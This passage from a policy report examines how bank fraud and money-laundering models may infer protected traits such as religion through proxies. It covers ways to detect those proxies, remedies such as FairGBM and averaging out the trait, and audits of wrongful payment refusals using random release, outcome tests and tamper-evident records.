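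*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Visa trained on about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders. It predicts the details of each cardholder's next payment and signals from the payment network, such as whether a payment was approved or declined. It more than doubled the performance of Visa's existing system at detecting abnormal behaviour, and Visa was working towards full deployment when the paper appeared. A model that learns to predict declines may also learn any bias in the banks' past refusals. Outsiders can't check the Visa model's inputs, because Visa keeps most of their names secret.

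Another Visa model is the clearest example of a foundation model recovering information that its builders had left out. In *TransactionGPT*, Dou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a version on restaurant payments without location data and asked it to predict where each customer would eat next. The predicted restaurant was in the right state 84% of the time, the right city 42% of the time and the right ZIP code 28% of the time. The model had learned which restaurants tend to share customers, and those are usually close together. Banning location as an input to protect ethnic minorities would therefore have done little to stop this model from inferring location.

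Revolut's model, described in *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026), draws on a wider range of data. It was trained on 24 billion events from 26 million user records in 111 countries. The events include payments, trading, messages from the company and activity in the app. The model also reads text fields such as transaction descriptions, where the name of a mosque or a political party might appear. The largest version caught 65% more fraud than Revolut's specialised fraud model, and its fraud alerts were correct 17% more often. With gains like these, a bank would be reluctant to give up the data.

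At Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, a similar model informs credit decisions for more than 100 million users. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same method, using the amount, date and description of each transaction, also predicts customers' incomes better than the bank's earlier models did. This shows that one set of payment records can reveal quite different facts about a person, though the paper does not concern payment refusals.

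*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes a card-payment risk model from Ant International that also uses relationships between users. These relationships could reveal a trait even if the customer's own purchases don't. Similarly, in the study that Dwork and colleagues cited, the preferences of a man's Facebook friends revealed a trait of his. Less is public about Stripe's model, and Dou and colleagues list Stripe among the firms that have disclosed only "vague or incomplete information".

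The main evaluations in the Visa, Revolut and Nubank papers cover tasks such as fraud, credit risk, income and product recommendations. None of them measures how well the model reveals sex, ethnicity, religion or another protected trait. The effort required is unlikely to be the reason, because Ostroukhov and colleagues routinely train simple probes on their embeddings to see whether a new task is worth pursuing, and each probe usually takes a couple of minutes. A firm with labels for a protected trait could test for it just as quickly.

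A simple probe can miss information, though. When Revolut's researchers retrained a small part of the largest model to detect fraud, it caught 13% more fraud than a simple probe on the same model's embeddings, and its alerts were correct 24% more often. A bank that reports that a probe found little sign of the banned trait should therefore have to show that it also tried a stronger probe.

### Testing whether the score uses the trait

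The final step compares equally risky payments. For card fraud, the tester can take payments that no cardholder disputed and check whether the payment model's score rises with the probe's estimate of the trait. Customers the probe misclassifies are especially informative, such as the 98 people outside the minority who had all three purchase patterns. If their legitimate payments also get high scores, the model is penalising the patterns.

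Testing is harder for money laundering because the bank's records may be wrong about the risk. In the earlier example, the true rate was 10 in every 10,000 transfers for both groups, but the recorded rates were 6 for the minority and 2 for everyone else. The model without a religion field gave them average scores of 2.8 and 2.1, respectively. Someone who knew the true rates would see a bias against the minority, but someone who trusted the records would compare the minority's score of 2.8 with its recorded rate of 6 and conclude that the model was too lenient.

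The bank could get better labels by investigating a random sample of transfers, whatever their scores, but this is expensive. If it investigated 10,000 transfers from each group, it would find about 10 cases in each, and a count of 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 5 to 18 per 10,000. The sample would probably refute the claim that the minority is three times as risky, but it could not rule out a small difference.

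Errors in estimated traits affect this step too. Suppose a quarter of the customers the bank labels as minority actually belong to the majority. The minority's measured average score would fall from 2.8 to about 2.6, and the gap with everyone else would shrink from 0.7 to about 0.5. Xin and colleagues show that mislabelling generally mixes the groups in this way, which tends to hide disparities.

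Estimating race from surnames and addresses can also exaggerate differences in scores between groups. These estimates are most likely to identify members of a minority who live in areas where most residents belong to it. If those areas are also poorer, and the model gives higher scores to people in poor areas, the customers labelled as minority will have higher average scores than the minority as a whole. Xin and colleagues found errors of this kind when they linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums in their ZIP codes. The errors varied with the racial makeup and economic conditions of the area, and were still related to premiums after the researchers controlled for other factors. Estimates that are right about most people can therefore still mislead a bank about how its model treats a minority.

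A customer may want to know whether a refusal relied on a proxy. Sonna and Grastien propose a method for testing single decisions. It starts with all the details the model has about the person and drops them one at a time, restoring any whose absence could change the decision. The details that remain are enough to guarantee the result. If everyone in the real population who shares them also has the same protected trait, they are a proxy for it. A decision may have several such sets of details, and it counts as biased only if every set is a proxy or includes the trait itself.

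In the German credit example, the details that guaranteed one man's approval included being single and borrowing to buy a car, which together served as a proxy. But the method requires a perfect match between the details and the trait, so it would not flag a refusal based on the three purchase patterns, because some customers who share them are not in the minority. It is also much easier to apply to the example's ten yes-or-no details than to a fraud model with hundreds of numeric inputs.

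Evidence that a model infers a trait does not prove that it harms people with that trait. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, study models whose predictions must follow the same pattern in both groups even though the model can't see who belongs to which. They cite a proof that the most accurate such model implicitly infers the trait and corrects for it. A ban on all inference would also ban this correction. The direction in which scores shift therefore matters as much as whether they shift.

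### The privacy cost

A bank that runs this test creates sensitive information it did not have before. The survey covers 3,000 people, but the probe can estimate the religion of all 100,000 customers. Anyone at the bank who obtained these estimates could use them to target advertisements, or to deliberately do what the ban was meant to prevent.

An outside body could reduce this risk by collecting the labels, training the probe and giving the bank only the accuracy figures and the list of flagged inputs. It should also withhold results for very small regions, since reporting that two of a shop's three customers belong to a minority would almost identify them. Deleting the labels afterwards would protect volunteers best, but the bank would need a new survey each time it retrained the model. Keeping the labels for a fixed period and deleting the probe after each test is probably better.

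Some customers will still refuse to take part, and a supervisor shouldn't treat their refusal as evidence that nothing is wrong. People whose payments have been blocked because of their religion have good reason not to disclose it to a bank.

### Language models that review alerts

A bank may use a language model to decide which alerts from its fraud, money-laundering or sanctions filters need a person's attention. The model would read names and payment references as ordinary text. The bank can't simply delete them, because a reviewer needs the name to judge whether a customer is the person on a sanctions list.

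Sharma summarises several relevant studies of language models. Anthis and colleagues argued in 2025 that general-purpose models can't meet the standard of being unaware of a trait, partly because they can infer it from what they read. Hofmann and colleagues found that, in hypothetical cases, models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English on the basis of dialect alone. Kondapally and colleagues found that this kind of bias grew when a model compared texts in different dialects. These experiments concern dialect, so they don't show how a model would treat a name on a payment alert. But if the bank's system reviews alerts in batches, they suggest testing alerts both singly and in batches.

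Names are easy to test with the method Agan and Starr used on employers. The tester takes 1,000 old alerts, makes two copies of each that differ only in the customer's name, and gives both to the model. Suppose the model escalates 60 alerts only when the name sounds Muslim and 20 only when it doesn't, and treats the other 920 pairs alike. If names made no difference, the 80 mismatched pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur far less than once in 1,000 tests. The tester can also swap payment references, for instance by changing "mosque roof fund" to "church roof fund".

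This test needs no information about real customers' religion, so it avoids most of the privacy harm. It also doesn't require knowing the payment's true risk, because both copies describe the same payment. A bank could apply it to any payment model that reads names or references, but it can't easily swap the years of purchases that also reveal a customer's background.

Sanctions alerts need more care because the name is legitimate evidence. If the original name nearly matches one on the list and the replacement doesn't, the model should treat them differently, so the tester has to change the list entry as well to make both versions match equally closely. A name can suggest age or social class as well as religion, so the tester should use many names for each group. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester should also run identical copies of each alert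 to see how often the decision changes.

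## Choosing a remedy when a proxy is found

A bank that finds a proxy in its payment model has five main choices:

- delete the input
- alter it so that it reveals less about the trait
- train the model with the trait, then average out the trait's effect
- limit the gap in false refusal rates between groups
- keep the input and justify it

The remedies differ in how much fraud the bank misses and in whether it must know the trait the proxy stands for each time it scores a customer's payment.

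### Deleting the input

Lenders typically delete inputs that they identify as proxies, according to Sharma. Deletion requires no data on the trait beyond the sample that exposed the proxy, and an inspector can confirm it from the list of inputs. However, the system becomes worse at catching fraud if the deleted input provided useful information that the other inputs can't supply.

Deleting a proxy fails when the remaining inputs together reveal the trait. In the earlier example, a religious minority made up only 2% of all customers but 71% of those with all three purchase patterns. If the bank deletes the strongest pattern, payments to certain online bookshops, 1,380 customers still match the other two, and 400 of them (29%) belong to the minority. That is just above the 28% limit from Sharma's test.

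*Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on two simulated sets of card transactions, with and without the cardholder's gender. The threshold was set so that the models made five false refusals for every fraud they caught. The gap between men's and women's false refusal rates looked negligible in percentage points, because false refusals were rare for both, but it was significant as a fraction of the higher rate. Leaving gender out did not narrow the gap, probably because other inputs revealed gender. Real cardholders may differ from simulated ones, so the size of the gap is less informative than the fact that removing gender did not reduce it.

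Deleting an input can also make refusals less fair. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) added an invented trait to more than 500,000 real applications for accounts at a European bank, which let them control how the trait related to fraud. When the groups differed only in their fraud rates, withholding the trait balanced the error rates. They then added two inputs that made fraud easy to spot in one group but not in the other, and withholding the trait widened the gap in false refusals. A model that can't tell the groups apart probably applies warning signs learned from one group to honest members of the other.

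### Altering the input

Some proxies are useful enough that a bank will want to keep part of them. Sharma gives the example of a long credit history, which is strong evidence that a borrower is older. A bank could cap the values, for instance by recording every history longer than 15 years as 15. The input would then reveal less about age but still separate new borrowers from experienced ones.

Sharma's general method trains a second model, called an adjuster, to calculate a correction for each customer from their other inputs. The main model receives the original value plus the correction. Training favors corrections that lower the group's share in the most revealing range of values, and penalizes large ones. The bank needs data on the trait to train the adjuster but not to score a payment.

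In synthetic data where the group made up 20% of the records, the adjustment lowered the group's share in the most revealing range by 35% to 72%. Every input that had failed the proxy test then passed. When the proxy was also a strong predictor of the outcome, adjusting it preserved 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost.

Sharma also tried the method on Californian census data, using education to help predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. A moderate adjustment instead cut the share of people in the category "some other race" in the most revealing range from 29% to 16%, and kept about three-quarters of the AUC gained by using education. Adding random noise to education was much less efficient, losing nearly nine-tenths of that gain while lowering the share only to 26%. However, the full gain was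 less than 0.01, so deleting education would have reduced accuracy only slightly in this case.

The method weakens single inputs as proxies but leaves all the information that the inputs carry together. The adjuster calculates each correction from inputs that the main model also receives, so a flexible enough model could work out the correction and subtract it. A probe trained on all the inputs could do the same. A bank could therefore pass the single-input test on every field and still have a model that treats the minority exactly as before. Sharma suggests dealing with joint proxies by measuring and reducing disparate impact.

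### Averaging out the trait

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed another remedy in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). The firm includes the trait when it trains the model, then gives everyone the same average value of the trait when it makes decisions. Including the trait in training keeps the other inputs from acting as proxies for it, so their weights reflect only what they predict apart from the trait.

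In the earlier money-laundering example, the bank's biased records contained 6 cases per 10,000 transfers for the minority and 2 for everyone else, although the true rates were equal. A model trained without the religion field penalised the three purchase patterns instead. A model trained with the field would attribute the whole difference to religion and give the purchase patterns no weight. Averaging religion out would then give every customer the same score, about 2.1 per 10,000 (2% of 6 plus 98% of 2).

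With decision trees, the bank can score each payment twice, once as if the customer belonged to the minority and once as if not, and take the weighted average of the two scores. It can't simply enter an average value for religion, because the trees use religion as a yes-or-no value. The bank must know the trait for the customers in the training data, which for religion would require a large survey, but not for the customer whose payment it is scoring.

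The method should miss little extra fraud if religion has little direct effect on fraud, because it gives up only what the trait itself predicted. But it removes only the effect associated with the trait in the records. If analysts had been quicker to suspect all transfers to one country, whoever sent them, the model would learn that bias through the destination field, and averaging over religion would not remove it. The method also performs poorly when the same behaviour indicates different levels of fraud risk in different groups. If a minority makes up 2% of customers, the weighted average is almost entirely the score for a majority customer, so a migrant's routine payday transfer could look suspicious.

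### Limiting the gap in false refusals

A bank can leave the inputs alone and control the results. The simplest way is to set a separate threshold for each group so that the bank refuses the same share of honest customers in each. *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (2022) describes an online fraud model with a threshold for each country, which considerably reduced the bias against some countries. This method requires knowing each customer's group, and payment data often includes a country but rarely a religion. The bank could estimate religion with a probe and use the estimate to correct the scores, but Generali Lince and colleagues report that corrections based on an estimated trait generally fail to equalise predictions between groups.

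The alternative is to build the limit into training, which requires the trait only for past customers. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, did this for gradient boosting, the technique that many banks use to detect fraud. Their program looks for trees that minimise

prediction error + λ × (gap in false refusal rates − permitted gap).

The weight λ starts at zero. After each tree, the program measures the gap and raises λ if the gap exceeds the limit, so the next tree does more to reduce the gap. Otherwise it lowers λ, though never below zero. A false refusal rate changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so small improvements in the scores often leave it unchanged. The program therefore fits the trees to a smooth substitute that rises with honest customers' scores, and uses the actual rates to update λ.

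The best published tests concern fraudulent applications for bank accounts, not payments. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) released the Bank Account Fraud datasets. These are six synthetic datasets of a million applications each, modelled on real applications to a large bank. The researchers compared applicants over 50 with everyone else, using a threshold that refused 5% of honest applicants. Without a remedy, the best models were more than three times as likely to refuse an honest older applicant as an honest younger one.

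Cruz and colleagues tested remedies on a similar in-house dataset of more than 500,000 real applications to a European bank. They compared applicants under 50 with those aged 50 or over, and again allowed the models to refuse at most 5% of honest applicants. They trained 100 versions of FairGBM and of an ordinary model, then chose among them either mainly by how much fraud they caught or by weighting fraud detection and fairness equally. They also tested two older methods that retrain the model with different weights for different applicants.

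| Method | Main criterion for choosing the model | Fraud caught | Lower group's false refusal rate as a share of the higher group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the gap | Fraud caught | 67.3% | 36% |
| No limit on the gap | Both equally | 55.8% | 78% |
| FairGBM | Fraud caught | 66.6% | 80% |
| FairGBM | Both equally | 64.7% | 90% |
| Reweighting, random search | Fraud caught | 38.2% | 82% |
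| Reweighting, grid search | Fraud caught | 23.8% | 98% |

In the last column, 100% would mean no gap. With no limit, the worse-treated group's rate was about 2.8 times the other's. FairGBM reduced this to about 1.25 times, and fraud caught fell by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Of the two older methods, random search narrowed the gap about as much as FairGBM, and grid search nearly closed it, but both missed most of the fraud. The figures are averages. FairGBM's 80% varied by about 9 points between trials, so a bank that trained one model might do noticeably better or worse.

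The overall refusal rate stayed near its 5% cap, so the refusals that older applicants avoided moved to younger ones. If a fifth of 100,000 honest applicants are 50 or over and are the worse-treated group, the ratios in the table imply that FairGBM would cut their false refusals from about 2,050 (10.2%) to 1,190 (5.9%). False refusals of younger applicants would rise from about 2,950 (3.7%) to 3,810 (4.8%). A rule that limits the gap between groups should therefore also cap the overall rate, as this experiment did.

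Equal false refusal rates can also conflict with other kinds of equality. Using the earlier symbols, with *s* for the share of refusals that are false,

*f* = *c* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × *s*/(1 − *s*).

Suppose 0.2% of one group's payments are fraudulent and 0.1% of another's. If the model catches 80% of the fraud in each group, and 90% of the payments it refuses in each are honest, it must refuse about 1.44% of honest payments in the first group and 0.72% in the second. To equalise these rates with the same data, the bank has to catch less of the first group's fraud or refuse more honest payments in the second. If criminals are targeting the first group, catching less fraud means more of its members are robbed. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found a similar pattern on four standard datasets, none of which concerned fraud. Existing remedies shifted unfairness from one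 measure to another without improving all of them.

Cruz and colleagues warn that a model trained to equalise false refusals at one threshold probably won't do so at others. The bank should therefore measure the gap in false refusals again whenever it moves the threshold.

Less is known about payments themselves. Kamalaruban and colleagues describe their study as the first published bias audit of payment fraud models, and the only remedy they tested was leaving gender out. Newer work such as *Fair for a few* (2025) and *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also uses the account-opening data. FairGBM's method should carry over to card fraud, where banks use similar models, but it may reduce performance more there because payment fraud is much rarer. A bank would have fewer cases to learn from, especially in a small minority.

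### Keeping the input and searching for an alternative

The last choice is to keep the proxy and show that it predicts real fraud. The bank misses no additional fraud this way, but this choice is the easiest to abuse, because almost any input improves a model slightly. Biased labels make abuse even easier. A bank that relied on the laundering records in the earlier example could claim to have shown that the minority's purchases predict crime, when they predict only whom its analysts investigate. The bank should have to justify the proxy with labels that don't depend on its own suspicions, such as cardholders' disputes or investigations of randomly chosen transfers.

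The bank should also have to look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. To do this, it trains many models with different inputs, settings and limits on the gap, then compares them on later payments it has not yet used. FairGBM would be a good candidate in the account-opening experiment, where it caught 66.6% of the fraud, while an ordinary model chosen for a similar gap caught 55.8%. A search that covered only ordinary models would have greatly overstated how much fraud detection the bank had to give up to narrow the gap.

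People disagree about what "about as well" means. Sharma notes an argument that a lender need not adopt an alternative that fails its "business objective", however the lender defines it. On that view, a bank could reject any model that caught slightly less fraud. With 100,000 honest applicants and about 1,000 fraudulent ones, FairGBM would miss about 7 more frauds than the ordinary model. At €5,000 each, the bank would lose €35,000. Jesus and colleagues point out that a few percentage points can mean millions in losses at a large bank. But the researchers could not distinguish a difference of 0.7 points from chance, and a bank can hardly use it to call FairGBM worse if it would not accept such weak evidence for other decisions.

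The choice of measure also matters, because two models can catch the same number of frauds while one misses the most expensive ones. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore also measure the share of fraud caught by value. A supervisor could settle much of the dispute by requiring the bank to set its measure and the loss it will accept before the search, for example up to 1% of the value of the fraud it prevents. The supervisor should also check the chosen model on new data. Pombal and colleagues found that when one group was very small, chance alone could make a model look fair in one sample and unfair in another. A bank that compares 100 models will probably find one that looks fair by luck.

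### The objection that fairness requires using the trait

Critics argue that a bank can't equalise outcomes without using the protected trait, and that using it may itself be disparate treatment. This argument is strongest against separate thresholds for each group. If a payment with a score of 0.92 goes through for a customer from a religious minority, but an identical payment from someone else is refused, the difference is due to religion. *Multiple Attribute Fairness* leaves all protected traits out of its fraud model to avoid disparate treatment, but then uses one of them, country, to set the thresholds.

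The other remedies can use the trait only in training, so that two payments with the same details get the same score whatever the customer's religion. A bank can go further by training candidate models without the trait and using it only to compare their results. Someone who thinks that any decision made with a group's results in mind is disparate treatment would object to both approaches, but would also have to object to deleting a proxy after testing for one, since the bank deletes it because of the trait. Sharma acknowledges that nobody has definitively established whether the law permits these uses of demographic data in training, so a legislator who wants banks to use such remedies should say so expressly.

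### The objection that criminals will adapt

A second objection is that criminals will exploit any input the model has to ignore. If a bank is not allowed to consider where a transfer is going, thieves will send money to the countries it used to watch. Account-opening fraud gives this argument some support. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters impersonate older people because banks give older customers larger credit lines. A model that is more lenient towards older applicants could make their identities even more attractive to steal.

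The risk from deleting an input depends on whether criminals know it is gone and can control it. They can easily choose a destination country, but it is much harder for a thief with a stolen card to fake five years of its owner's purchases at particular grocers. Keeping every input doesn't protect the bank permanently either, because criminals also exploit the inputs a model relies on, for instance by imitating the customers it trusts most. The objection applies most strongly to deletion, since a limit on how differently the model treats groups of customers still lets it use the destination in combination with other evidence, and the bank can retrain it when criminals change their methods.

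### A decision rule

The bank should first measure how much real risk the input predicts by comparing models with and without the input on labels the bank trusts. If the input makes no measurable difference to the fraud caught, the bank should delete it, even if the proxy is weak and a refusal would do little harm. It should then repeat the probe and measure the gap again, in case other inputs now act as the proxy. If the only labels come from analysts who may be biased, the bank should investigate a random sample before it accepts any justification for the input, and could average out the trait in the meantime.

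If the input does predict real fraud, the remedy depends on whether it reveals the trait by itself or only in combination with other inputs. If a single input reveals the trait, the bank should look for more direct evidence of the risk, such as whether the customer is on the phone to a stranger. If it can't find any, it should alter the input. When many inputs reveal the trait together, changing them one by one will achieve little, so the bank should limit the gap during training. It should do the same if a gap remains after it alters a single input.

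The more harm a refusal would do, the more missed fraud the bank should accept. If a shopper can use another card, the bank could keep a proxy after an honest search finds no alternative that keeps missed fraud within the agreed limit. For rent, wages or relief money, that limit should be higher, and the bank should hold a doubtful payment for a check before refusing it. When a relief charity sends money to Syria, the destination is a strong proxy, the risk is real, and a refusal would do serious harm. The bank should keep the destination as an input, limit the gap in false refusals between groups, and not block the payment on the basis of the score alone.

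## Auditing who is wrongly refused

A bank can limit the gap in false refusals between groups only if it can count false refusals. Cardholders' disputes usually reveal the fraud in the card payments it allows, but a refused payment leaves no charge to dispute. If the bank blocks the €240 payment for the coat, its records look the same whether it stopped a thief or an honest shopper.

The missing outcomes also harm the firm's own models. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about fraud control at Stripe, describes a firm that trains a new model a year after its first, with the same method and the same amount of data. The new model performs much worse because the old one had blocked the payments that would have been most useful for training. Firms therefore have a commercial reason to find out how the payments they refused would have turned out.

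### Releasing a random sample

Stripe's solution was to let through a few of the payments its model would have blocked. In the simplest version, a program releases a random 5% of the payments that score above the threshold, so each released payment represents 20. In Manapat's hypothetical example, 100,000 out of 1,000,000 payments score above the threshold. The firm releases 5,000 of them and waits for disputes, and 1,000 turn out to be legitimate. This implies that blocking all 100,000 would have wrongly refused about 20,000 payments.

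Releasing the same share of payments at every score wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends releasing many payments just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores, perhaps one in 10,000. Each released payment then counts as 1/*q* payments, where *q* is its probability of release, so a payment with a one in 10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000. Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day measurement period. In an audit of a small minority, one such payment could reverse the result, so the auditor should set a minimum for *q*.

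Cardholders and thieves both often try again at once after a card is declined, so the firm should release or block a whole checkout session, not each attempt separately. Releasing a session reveals little if the next firm in the chain refuses the payment anyway.

Stripe's *How we built it* reports that the company's fraud tool wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If the tool catches 80% of fraud, about 56% of the payments it refuses are legitimate. A firm needs random release, or something like it, to support such a figure. For a fairness audit, the firm must also break the figure down by group, which Stripe's article does not do.

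### How many payments an audit needs

Suppose 90% of refusals are false among a religious minority and 86% among everyone else. To detect that difference, the auditor needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.14) / 0.04² ≈ 1,030

released payments from each group. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting this one if it does. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a gap half as large would take about four times as many payments.

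The minority's 1,030 payments are the hardest to collect. If the bank releases 1% of its refusals and the minority accounts for 2% of them, only one refusal in 5,000 is a released minority payment, so the audit needs about 5 million refusals. The model in the report's first example refused 5,795 payments per million, so it would have to screen nearly 900 million payments to produce that many. Only the largest firms could finish such an audit in a reasonable time.

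Oversampling the minority makes the audit much smaller. If the bank releases 20% of the minority's refusals and 0.4% of everyone else's, it needs only about 260,000 refusals to sample from. It also lets through about 250 frauds instead of 7,200, because it no longer releases 50,000 majority payments to get 1,030 from the minority. If each fraud cost as much as the coat, the loss would fall from about €1.7 million to €60,000.

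To oversample a minority, however, the bank must know or estimate who belongs to it and treat their payments differently because of that. More payments by honest members then go through, but so do more payments by thieves using members' stolen cards. A legislator who wants such audits should expressly authorise this use of the trait.

### Who pays, and what nobody can release

Manapat describes giving the experiment a budget, such as $10,000 a month of fraud that the firm deliberately allows. But the firm that runs the experiment may not be the one that loses the money. In *Transaction risk prevention*, Stripe tells merchants that they are "ultimately responsible" for the payments they accept, including fraudulent ones. On those terms, merchants would lose money when a processor randomly released fraudulent payments, unless the processor repaid them.

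With bank transfers, the cost could fall on customers, who already bear most of the fraud losses. A bank that released a suspected scam payment to improve its statistics would be risking a customer's savings. It should repay every loss from these releases without waiting for a claim, and exclude any payment large enough to ruin the customer before the refund arrived.

A bank is never allowed to release a payment that truly matches a sanctions list, even for research. An audit doesn't require releasing it, because a reviewer can check the customer's date of birth and passport against the list while the payment stays blocked. An independent team could do this for a random sample of blocked payments.

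Wrongful refusals are harder to audit when the suspicion is money laundering. A released transfer rarely produces a complaint, so the bank usually doesn't learn whether the suspicion was right, and in some countries a bank that has reported a transfer needs the authorities' consent to carry it out. The bank would have to investigate a random sample of refused transfers instead. Random release therefore works best for card purchases, though the record of de-risking suggests that wrongful refusal is a greater concern for transfers abroad.

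### Asking customers and sending test payments

A bank can also ask a random sample of refused customers whether they made the payment. Suppose it contacts 1,000 and 400 reply, of whom 380 say the payment was theirs. Among those who replied, 95% of refusals were false, but the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 38%, if none of the other 600 payments was genuine, to 98%, if all of them were. The bank will therefore learn more from a small sample with a 90% response rate than from writing to every refused customer and getting few replies.

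If auditors ask customers whether they made a refused payment, scam victims will truthfully say yes, so some correct refusals will be counted as mistakes. In a money-laundering case, even asking could break the rule against tipping off suspects.

Matched tests don't depend on anyone's answers. Two testers with similar accounts might send the same amount on the same day to two relief charities of similar size in the same country, one Muslim and one Christian. Swapping the charities' names in the bank's own model would be cheaper, but a real payment also tests the correspondent banks and every other firm that handles it. Testers can apply for accounts in the same way, but they would need genuine identity documents, so a regulator would have to recruit real people with similar finances or authorise invented identities.

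Refusals are rare, so detecting small differences takes many test payments. If the false refusal rates were 2.3% and 0.3%, as in the earlier example, roughly 500 payments to each charity would be enough. If they were 0.6% and 0.3%, the testers would need about 7,800 to each, and that many similar transfers would themselves look suspicious. A new test account also lacks the years of purchases that can reveal a customer's religion. Matched tests are therefore good at detecting a model that penalises a payee's name but poor at detecting joint proxies, so a bank that passes could still have a biased model.

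### Comparing fraud rates among refused payments

Once an auditor knows how the released payments turned out, the obvious next step is to compare the share of fraud among each group's refusals, which economists call an outcome test. If a bank refuses the minority's payments on weaker evidence, a smaller share of those payments should turn out to be fraudulent. On this reasoning, finding that 90% of the minority's refused payments were legitimate, compared with 86% of everyone else's, suggests that the bank is harder on the minority.

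Two invented cases show that the reasoning can fail in both directions. In the first, the bank refuses every payment with at least a 10% risk of fraud, whoever makes it. In the second, it refuses the minority's payments with at least a 5% risk.

| Bank's standard | Minority's 1,000 refusals | Frauds | Others' 1,000 refusals | Frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both | 1,000 at 10% risk | 100 | 900 at 10%, 100 at 50% | 140 |
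| Stricter for the minority | 800 at 5%, 200 at 50% | 140 | 900 at 10%, 100 at 50% | 140 |

The test shows a gap when everyone is held to the same standard, because criminals made more blatant attempts on the majority's accounts. If the minority is held to the stricter standard, the gap disappears, because the blatant frauds among its refused payments offset the refusals based on weak evidence.

An auditor can avoid much of this problem by comparing payments that score just above the threshold. The fraud rates there are both 10% if the two groups face the same standard, but 5% and 10% if one group faces a stricter standard. About 430 released payments per group would be enough to detect the difference between 5% and 10%. Manapat's schedule already concentrates releases near the threshold, so a firm that follows it collects the data this comparison needs.

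The auditor should also estimate each group's false refusal rate, because equal fraud rates at the threshold don't prove that the model is fair. A bank might ignore the payment histories that would clear most migrants, which would make all their transfers home look equally risky. The scores could then be right on average even if the model refused far too many honest payments.

### When the auditor has to guess the trait

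Most of these tests require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. Suppose the auditor uses the three purchase patterns from the earlier example to identify the minority, and 71% of the refusals in the resulting group come from actual members. The group's measured share of false refusals would then be about 88.8% instead of 90%. The gap would shrink from 4 points to 2.8, and the auditor would need about 2,100 released payments from each group to detect it.

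The North Carolina results of Xin and colleagues show that this mixing isn't the only error, which makes it harder to correct for. Among 1.85 million voters, their method labelled about a third of Black voters as white, and more than a fifth of the voters it labelled Black were white. The researchers then compared the average car insurance premiums for each voter's ZIP code, age and sex.

| Extra monthly premium compared with white voters | Black voters | Asian voters |
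|---|---|---|
| Using self-reported race | $2.66 | $2.04 |
| Expected with guessed race, from mixing alone | $1.71 | $1.68 |
| Found with guessed race | $3.42 | $1.77 |

For Black voters, mixing up the groups should by itself have reduced the measured difference by about a third. But the guessed labels overstated the difference by more than a quarter, because errors linked to neighbourhoods had a larger effect in the opposite direction. For Asian voters, the guessed labels understated the difference. An audit of payment refusals could be wrong in either direction wherever refusals also vary by neighbourhood.

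Xin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that guessed labels can generally establish only a range of possible values for a disparity. An audit should report that range and test the guesses on customers of the same bank who have stated their trait. It should also separately report the refusal rate for customers whose trait is missing. If people whose payments have failed are less willing to answer a survey about religion, leaving out those who didn't answer will make the bank look fairer than it is.

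### The record of a refusal

An auditor can test only what the firm has kept. Each item in the table below would have filled a gap in the inquiries into de-risking and debanking.

| What the record should contain | Gap it would have filled |
|---|---|
| The inputs exactly as the model received them | WePay's screening flagged "MAGA", but nobody has reported how many payments failed as a result |
| The model version and the fixed rules in force | Banks changed their policies between 2020 and 2025, so a refusal may not match the policy that examiners later read |
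| The score, the threshold, and who last changed the threshold and why | Investigators disagreed about how much Operation Choke Point had influenced banks |
| Every reason that contributed | British firms gave the FCA only one primary reason for each closure |
| The firm that made the decision | Charities could not tell whether their own bank or a correspondent had delayed a transfer |
| Any change by staff, with name and time | The PNC case came to light only because an employee wrote down the objection |
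| Any appeal and its result | The OCC searched nearly 100,000 complaints without establishing how many were justified |
| Proof that nobody has edited the record | JPMorgan employees removed references to a retailer's politics |

If the firm releases payments at random, it also needs to record each payment's chance of release and what the model would otherwise have done, as Manapat's system does.

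The reasons should come from the model's calculation at the time of the decision. Since 2020 Stripe has shown merchants which features contributed to a refusal, such as the number of cards used from the same internet address. These explanations help, but a feature that sounds neutral can be a proxy, so an auditor also needs the raw inputs. The firm should keep the same record for a random sample of the payments it allowed. Otherwise the auditor can count a group's refusals but can't compare how the model treated similar payments.

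A firm can protect the records from editing by linking them in a chain. Each new entry includes a short code that a program calculates from the previous entry. Changing a word in an old entry changes its code, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. If the firm also sends the latest code to an outside body every day, it can't secretly rebuild the whole chain. Staff correct mistakes by adding an entry, so the original remains visible. The chain can't show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it, and an employee who expects an audit may leave out the real reason.

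These records would contain the names of mosques and political parties, so the firm should encrypt them and delete them after a fixed period. Suspicious activity reports belong in a separate file that only specially authorised auditors can open. The ordinary record should look the same whether or not such a report exists, since a visible gap could tip off the customer.

### Who inspects the records

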